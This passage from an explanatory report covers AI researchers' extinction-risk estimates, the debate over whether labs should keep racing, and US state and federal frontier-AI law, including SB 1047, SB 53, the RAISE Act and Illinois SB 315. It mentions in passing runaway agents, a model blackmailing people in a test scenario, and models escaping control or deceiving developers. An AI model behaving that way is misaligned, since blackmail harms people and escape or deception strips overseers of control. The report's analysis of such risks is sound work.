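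Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected more of these responses. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported one from Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. Neel Nanda's estimate comes from video testimonies that the non-profit Palisade Research gathered later that month. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, described the testimonies.

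| Person | Affiliation | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leading to human extinction, no period reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly Google | 10% is reasonable | AI causing human extinction, no period reported |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control in the very near term |
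| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Gave none | Extinction, though he thought humanity would need luck to avoid other bad outcomes |
| Jacob Coxon | Formerly Anthropic | Gave none | AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade |

These statements differ more than the headlines suggested. Coxon's "could" is compatible with almost any probability, and Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, so it doesn't show that he expects disaster by 2030. His estimate is still more than twice the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which was for a broader range of disasters over a hundred years.

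Hubinger also disagreed with the part of Coxon's message that called Anthropic irresponsible, and wrote that the company was trying its best. Both men worked there and shared the same fear, but only Coxon concluded that he should leave.

Many other researchers put the risk far lower than Hubinger does, according to The Next Web, and some put it near zero because they don't think the field is heading for such a leap in ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, accepted that Coxon could testify to his colleagues' state of mind but doubted his expertise about human extinction. Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing everyone. This objection is stronger against predictions of extinction than against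 fears of losing control, since people could lose control permanently and survive.

The replies to Coxon are poor evidence of how common such fears are. People who agree with a viral post have more reason to reply than people who are indifferent to it, and Marks and others were describing the colleagues they knew. Few respondents in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, though that sample was mostly academics. A confidential survey of everyone at one AI company would be much better evidence.

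Coxon's large audience doesn't make him more credible either. His post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's reach to his writing after Americans had turned against data centres, and to the way repetition can make a claim more believable, a process that spreads true and false warnings equally well.

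Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the following weekend Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI still launched new models that month, though OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot".

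### Would someone else build it anyway?

People who keep building these systems usually start from the claim that superintelligence will arrive with or without them. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if the technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. On this view, a company that stops loses its influence over superintelligence without preventing it.

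The belief that rivals will race ahead is partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI's fear of Anthropic gives it a reason to hurry, which gives Anthropic a reason to fear OpenAI. Coxon told Axios that the people around him sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing ahead. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much their rivals' behaviour constrains them. Individual employees who refuse to take part could also matter more in AI than in most industries. Very few people have the skills to build a frontier model, as the writer Jasmine Sun pointed out in an interview that Qureshi summarises.

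Defenders can reply that the remaining companies would continue if one withdrew, and that Chinese developers would continue if all the American ones did. That is probably right for a company acting alone. But if someone will build superintelligence sooner or later, that is an argument against trying to prevent it forever, and most of the worried employees are asking for more time. If a rival would finish two years later, withdrawing gives the world up to two more years to work on safety. The prospect of rivals continuing is also no reason to refuse an agreement that binds every competitor.

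### Does a careful company make the race safer?

If superintelligence is coming anyway, it may be better for a careful company to build it first. The benefit of joining the race depends on how much safer that company is and how likely it is to win. Suppose the first superintelligence would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if a reckless company built it, and a 20% chance if a careful company did. If the careful company would have a 40% chance of winning, joining lowers the overall risk by 0.4 × 10, or 4 percentage points.

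But another strong competitor also makes the race faster, which leaves everyone less time for safety research. If the lost time adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins, the total falls from 30% to 28% and the careful company is right to join. If it adds 5 points, the total rises to 31% and the company has made things worse. In general, joining reduces the risk if

q × (b − a) > d

where q is the careful company's chance of winning, a and b are the risks if a careful or a reckless company wins, and d is the risk added by the faster race. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and a company in the race will be tempted to overestimate its own carefulness, b − a.

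Anthropic's February decision is the best evidence against a large b − a. If a careful company gives up burdensome precautions whenever its rivals lack them, it will behave much like its rivals when the danger is greatest. Anthropic's stated reason, that others would carry on regardless, would justify dropping almost any burdensome safeguard. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy issued between April and the end of May, though a revision can tighten a policy as well as loosen it.

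Anthropic defends itself by arguing that its example improves other companies' behaviour, which would lower b. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. Anthropic says the policy also led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. It says some other companies now have similar filters. These are real gains, but they came from safeguards that Anthropic could adopt on its own, and a retreat can set an example too. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

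### Does safety research need the most capable models?

Pachocki argues that progress on safety has usually come with progress in AI generally. For example, developers could not monitor chains of thought until they had models that reasoned in writing. Future models may also do much of the safety research.

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 supports this. It examined whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance after training on correct answers, then looked for ways to close it. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and most alignment work is harder to score. The agents' solution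 also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Pachocki's own account of monitoring shows that better models don't make safety easier in every respect. Safety researchers also need access to the best existing model, but that doesn't mean they need a better one next month. Staff from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research helped investigate OpenAI's runaway agents without building a frontier model of their own. A slower pace would give people like them more time to study each model before the next one replaced it.

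Pachocki's strongest argument for moving quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he wants good models to secure important systems before bad actors or rogue agents attack them. This argument is persuasive for cybersecurity, where defenders can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before others have one as good, but less so for superintelligence, because a defensive system that nobody can align or monitor would itself be a danger.

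### Benefits and biased judgement

Large expected benefits make the gamble easier to accept. Pachocki hopes aligned AI will develop new therapies and create material abundance. But Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said in his testimony for Palisade that it was "anybody's guess" whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or the death of everyone.

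The usual objection is that a slowdown would only delay the cures. Another is that the employees weighing those cures have a personal stake in the decision. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at one that might exceed $1 trillion. Many employees own shares and would become rich. Status also matters. Sun says "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, and several of the people Palisade filmed said their companies celebrated those who built new models more than those who urged caution.

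Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, replied to such suspicions that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. His sincerity is hard to test. But money and status push employees towards complacency, so these incentives can't easily explain why so many are afraid, though they could well explain why so many of the frightened employees find the case for staying convincing.

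### Choices open to a worried researcher

Pachocki stayed and continued to lead work on making AI more capable because he believes that only organisations at the frontier can shape what happens there. A researcher who stays for this reason should be able to name something the company does differently as a result, because otherwise outsiders cannot distinguish them from a researcher who isn't worried.

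Moving into safety work avoids some of this difficulty. Hubinger and Marks both try to solve the problem they warn about. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 because, he wrote, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he now leads safety research at Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar. But safety work can speed up the race by making AI easier to sell. Training models on human ratings of the models' answers, which Pachocki counts as progress on alignment, was also essential to the first successful AI assistants.

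Some employees speak out and keep their jobs. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI, and that Coxon's feelings were common among her peers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Current employees know more than former ones about the latest models and can still influence decisions, but they have to consider their employers when they choose their words. Zeteo's writers asked why they had taken so long to speak out.

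People who leave can speak more freely, which was Hinton's reason for quitting Google in 2023. Coxon first tried changing companies, moving from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He resigned four months later and left the industry. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning, rather than quietly keep working because "it's happening anyway". An employer can replace one pretraining researcher fairly easily, so most of the effect of his departure probably came from the publicity and the colleagues who supported him.

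Resignations that newspapers list together often have different causes. According to Gizmodo, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, reportedly left OpenAI because he thought it had become reluctant to publish research critical of AI. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy there, wanted better decision-making. Treating all of these resignations as responses to the danger of superintelligence would exaggerate how many employees have left because of it.

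A researcher can also promise to stop if enough others do. Suppose 100 people at a company could each do the work, and 60 of them would stop if at least 50 people did. None would stop alone, so all 100 keep working, and an observer might conclude that nobody is worried enough to act. If they can sign a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures, those 60 people stop. The pledge works without changing anyone's opinion because it removes the risk of making a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

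Company leaders face the same problem. Each would accept a slowdown but fears that a rival would exploit it, a situation Martin compares to a prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning in the July statement by AI workers came close to a conditional pledge, but the statement did not commit any signatory to stop. Such a pledge would be hard to enforce, and the company might replace the people who left. Anthropic reports that the human role is shrinking at every step of AI development, so a mass refusal by researchers would slow a company less with each new generation of models.

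### Are the warnings marketing?

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treated Hubinger's post as a threat. Luccioni and LaCroix share a more common suspicion, that such warnings are advertising. The best evidence for this is that the June warning came just after Anthropic filed to go public. Two months earlier, the company had announced that another model was too good at finding software flaws to release. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June paper.

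Anthropic has at times designed research to make an impression. In a well-known exercise, its model resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team saying the point was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers. The exercise was therefore meant to persuade, but it seems unlikely to have been a sales pitch, because its intended audience could regulate the company. The intent to persuade is still a reason to read the details of such experiments before repeating the headline.

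The September statements fit the marketing theory badly. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI, so he still had a stake in the industry he criticised. While Hubinger's employer was preparing to sell shares to the public, he announced that it had no plan for its central problem. Coxon also reported that executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. If fear were mainly a sales technique, they would probably sound more frightened in the press.

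Anthropic's plan to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" is limited evidence that people at the company fear what they build. Companies have to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, and disclosure protects them if investors sue later.

An employee's fear can be sincere while the company uses it selectively. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Voluntary reporting would be useful, but OpenAI could abandon it as easily as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause,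 which is one reason to want legally required audits.

Marcus argues instead that warnings enrich the companies, whatever the motive behind them. Whenever someone announces that AI will kill everyone, he writes, investors put in billions more. Investment did grow enormously over a decade of such warnings, but so did AI's abilities and the companies' revenues, which are more obvious reasons to invest. When Amodei and his rivals asked for a slowdown in September, AI stocks fell.

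## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of AI companies' voluntary safety promises into legal duties. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. All three mainly require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They are much milder than SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Industry opposition explains more of the shift to milder rules than public caution does, because most voters in the most balanced poll supported SB 1047.

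### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. According to The American Prospect, no model was thought to have cost that much at the time.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, also summarises this one. Before training a model, a developer would have needed good cybersecurity, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against "critical harm". Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause such harm or help someone cause it. According to Inside Global Tech, a developer that found an unreasonable risk could not have used the model or offered it to others. Developers would also have needed outside auditors, and a new state board would have set the auditing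 standards.

If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent danger, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

An early draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, set a stricter test. To make a "positive safety determination", a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping to make weapons that cause mass casualties or doing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. Few developers could honestly make that claim about a general-purpose model, because nobody can test every possible use. The final bill required reasonable care instead. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* adds that a developer would have been liable only for harm that its own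 model caused or materially enabled.

### Supporters and opponents

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, helped to write SB 1047, and the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, but others opposed it. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists several opponents, including Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of Answer.AI and Fast.AI, who thought the bill put undue burdens on development and could cause California to lose its lead.

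The companies were divided too. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk endorsed it although he runs an AI company. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then gave qualified support. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei's letter to Newsom, in which he wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

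Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the tech industry lobbied intensely. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged him to veto the bill. Three of them, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received $4.2 million over their careers from technology companies, AI investors and their employees, which was nearly half of the money from their largest contributors. But all three represent parts of Silicon Valley and might have opposed the bill without any donations.

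According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), some opponents also misdescribed which developers the bill covered, how far its shutdown requirement extended and how confident a developer had to be that its model was safe.

### Polls with opposite results

Both sides used polls to show that Californians agreed with them. Four of these polls, all from 2024, asked likely voters about the bill or a summary of it.

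| Poll | Month | What the question told respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for a co-sponsor | May | Companies must test for catastrophic harm and add safeguards | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI | July | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | August | Fines for small start-ups, a new state agency and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
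| AIPI with a sceptic of regulation | September | Audits and a new state board, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording of the August poll. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would make small start-ups pay "potentially" tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question didn't mention safety, or that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Even so, opponents of the bill were not a majority.

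The supporters' poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), was slanted in the opposite direction. It described AI that could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, and mentioned no costs or objections. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, included some opposing arguments in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), but chose them itself.

The September poll is the best evidence because people on both sides wrote the questions. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the institute's director worked on them with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The bill led by 37 points in this poll and trailed by 18 in the Chamber's, though the two were only a little over a month apart. The September poll used online panels rather than a random sample, but a bad sample is unlikely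 to explain so large a lead.

Support was below 62% when the September poll listed prominent people and organisations on each side, with 48% siding with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. Answers about who should regulate AI also depended on the wording. In the August poll, 51% preferred federal rules and 25% state rules. In the September poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only federal rules.

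Campaigners kept polling until the governor decided. In August, AIPI's *Poll* presented 65% support for the existing text as a reason to reject Anthropic's proposed changes. While Newsom was considering the bill, Economic Security Project Action, one of its co-sponsors, reported in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that 80% of American voters wanted him to sign it.

### Newsom's veto message

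In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous and agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His objections were to the bill's design and the evidence behind it.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computing power. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill held large systems to stringent standards even when they performed basic tasks, and took no account of whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI's abilities were developing.

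The first objection, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, implies that SB 1047 covered too few developers, while the second, that it burdened harmless uses, implies that it demanded too much of those it did cover. A law that met both objections would need officials to assess the risks of individual models, which might be more intrusive than SB 1047.

Newsom also wanted evidence of danger before California imposed strict duties, but gave none for his own warning that the bill might curtail innovation. He didn't estimate the loss of innovation or the reduction in risk, so the message doesn't show that the bill would do more harm than good. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when mistakes are small and reversible, but it is harder to justify when the first clear evidence might be an unprecedented catastrophe.

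Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This accurately describes much of the bill, but it omits the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, which gave the bill most of its force.

The size threshold was probably not Newsom's main objection, because exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. SB 53 also reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it exempts small developers even more completely. He could reply that a poorly targeted disclosure rule does less damage than a poorly targeted ban, but that would mean the strictness of the duties mattered more to him than which models they covered.

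### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group. Its June 2025 report advised legislators to focus on the dangers that AI adds to those of earlier technology. For example, a search engine can already find a paper on a deadly virus, so the added danger depends on how much more a model helps someone make the virus.

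The experts recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. They cited tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. AI companies likewise know more about their products' risks than anyone else, so a law requiring them to disclose what they know can provide the evidence Newsom had found missing.

Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations. The main duties of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are as follows.

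- A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model escaping its control. It must follow that framework, and must publish test results and other safety information when it releases a model.
- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
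- A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing such incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It requires companies to explain whether and how they manage this risk and holds them to that explanation, but it doesn't set a safety standard.

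That leaves companies a lot of freedom. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would allow a retreat like Anthropic's from its promise to pause. The whistleblower section covers few people. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining when he resigned from Anthropic, would probably not have qualified. The definition of an incident is also narrow. A model's escape from its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the developer generally has to report it only if the model did catastrophic damage or deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

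Legislators narrowed the bill in its last weeks "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower section and dropped independent audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already postponed the audits to 2030 so that enough auditing firms could develop. The new maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for larger companies.

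SB 53 departed from the experts' advice by not requiring independent evaluation and by using a revenue threshold. The experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build powerful models. Business groups cited that warning when they opposed the revenue threshold, and they also objected to the fines, reporting deadlines and whistleblower rules. Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did and would stop companies from cutting back on disclosure to compete.

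*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as good for both public safety and innovation, which the veto message had treated as in conflict.

### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original text applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

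Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She made the agreement while the White House was trying to limit state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her memo on it. The amendments, introduced in January 2026, replaced much of the act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

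New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* kept one rule that is stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, even if its investigation isn't complete. The act also creates an office to oversee large developers, who must register with it and pay its costs. An earlier version protected whistleblowers, but the amended act has no section on them.

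Illinois went further in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. The auditor and the company must have no financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York require nothing similar.

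The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. But outsiders would at least learn whether the company had kept its published promises, which they otherwise have to take on trust.

| Text | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Tests, safeguards, shutdown ability and audits; no release if the risk is unreasonable | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Strict safety determination dropped, then the whole bill vetoed |
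| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | Over 10²⁶ calculations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Audits, $10 million fines and protection for contractors dropped |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Published framework, reports within 72 hours, registration | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines of $10 million and $30 million and whistleblower protection dropped |
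| Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Published framework and annual audits from 2028, reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits restored |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $300 million on computing to train a model, and its tests show the model can help amateurs make a deadly virus. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to reduce the danger or keep the model off the market. If it released the model anyway and people died, it could have faced a $30 million fine. Under the three laws that passed, it may release the model if its own framework allows this and it publishes a summary of its tests. It risks a $1 million fine if it breaks its framework or leaves out the results. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would check whether it had followed its framework. Victims might still be able to sue under other laws,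 which the New York and Illinois acts leave in place.

A rival proposal in Illinois would have given companies legal protection in exchange for disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, offered developers immunity from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Campaigners for risk disclosure therefore need to check what companies would get in return.

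### Why the disclosure rules passed

Disclosure may be what divided experts and an ambivalent public can agree on. This fits the experts well, since the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about red lines but almost all favoured transparency. Anthropic was unsure about SB 1047 but firmly supported SB 53.

It fits the public less well. Californians have mixed views of AI, and large majorities also supported protection for whistleblowers in a survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But most voters still supported SB 1047 after reading arguments from both sides. No pollster asked them to choose between that bill and a disclosure law, so they may have been content with either. Since few voters rank AI among their main concerns, a governor could reject the stricter bill with little political risk.

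Lobbying is the best explanation for the loss of audits and large fines in California. The version of SB 53 with audits had passed the committee 10 to 0. Legislators removed the audits afterwards, and the committee's analysis attributes the change to the bill's opponents. The evidence that lobbying caused the 2024 veto is weaker. Governor Newsom was under heavy pressure from the industry, but he gave reasons he could have sincerely believed, and nobody can know what he would have done without the lobbying.

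Limited evidence about the risks could explain why no state has banned the release of dangerous models. The committee quotes an international panel of experts, who say that early rules may turn out to be useless but that waiting for proof may leave no time to act. But limited evidence doesn't explain why California dropped audits, because audits would help produce better evidence and Newsom's own experts had recommended independent evaluation.

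None of these reasons fully explains why Illinois adopted the audits California had dropped less than a year earlier. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of resisting such audits. The companies may have become more worried, or may have preferred an audit of rules they write themselves to something stricter. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the law, said Congress had not passed similar legislation because many of its members were "captive to special interests".

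## The federal government and the November 2026 elections

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, although more than eight in ten Americans wanted compulsory safety standards for AI companies. The main obstacle was a stalemate over state AI laws. The White House and the industry's largest campaign group wanted a light national standard that would override them (preemption). Most Democrats and some Republicans wouldn't give up the state laws without strong federal rules in return. President Trump also opposed limits on AI development and could veto any that Congress passed. Few voters cared enough to vote against a politician over the lack of a law.

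### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. A state that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. By July 1 the moratorium had shrunk to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The Senate voted 99–1 that day to remove it from the bill. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the vote followed heavy media scrutiny and opposition from both parties.

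The vote is weak evidence that senators feared superintelligence. By one count, the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects including deepfakes and self-driving cars, so senators had many reasons to reject it. Children's safety was a prominent one. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led 77 organisations against the moratorium and commissioned a survey of 1,022 voters. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that Republicans opposed the provision by 50% to 31%. It also reports that 70% of voters said Congress should not block state rules because this could weaken protections for children and teenagers, but the question itself included that argument.

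In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws. Trump supported the effort, claiming that AI investment had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress declined again, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

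A president can't repeal a state law, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. Axios therefore predicted in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) that an executive order on those laws would have "far less teeth than legislation". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists other routes the administration tried that year. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Neither document is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

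Colorado's experience suggests that lawsuits may weaken state AI laws even without a federal statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI Act. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a milder one that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new version lacked "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing is consistent with the lawsuits having influenced the state's legislators, but they may have had other reasons for the change.

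### Federal rules in exchange for state laws

The most serious attempt at a compromise was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It combined transparency rules and outside audits with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The audits would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Many House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about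 the dangers of advanced AI.

Such a bargain is difficult because each side can hope to do better by waiting. Companies want a federal law mainly because it would replace differing state rules. Supporters of the state laws would be giving up existing rules in California, New York and Illinois for federal audits that a later Congress or an unsympathetic agency could weaken. If they wait, the industry could get help from the courts, and safety advocates could get more state laws and a friendlier Congress after the elections.

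By November the leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan. It would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. If Congress required companies to report incidents within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to follow the federal deadline. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. This would be unclear if a state had a slower deadline but a broader definition of an incident.

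Americans who dislike preemption may still prefer a national AI law and want to keep their state's law only until there is one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% weren't sure.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and AI executives called for a slowdown, which made the month a good test of whether public alarm could break the stalemate. Members of both chambers had already introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the bills on frontier AI became law. But a month is very little time for Congress to pass a law, especially just before an election, so what politicians proposed and refused is more informative than the lack of a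 statute.

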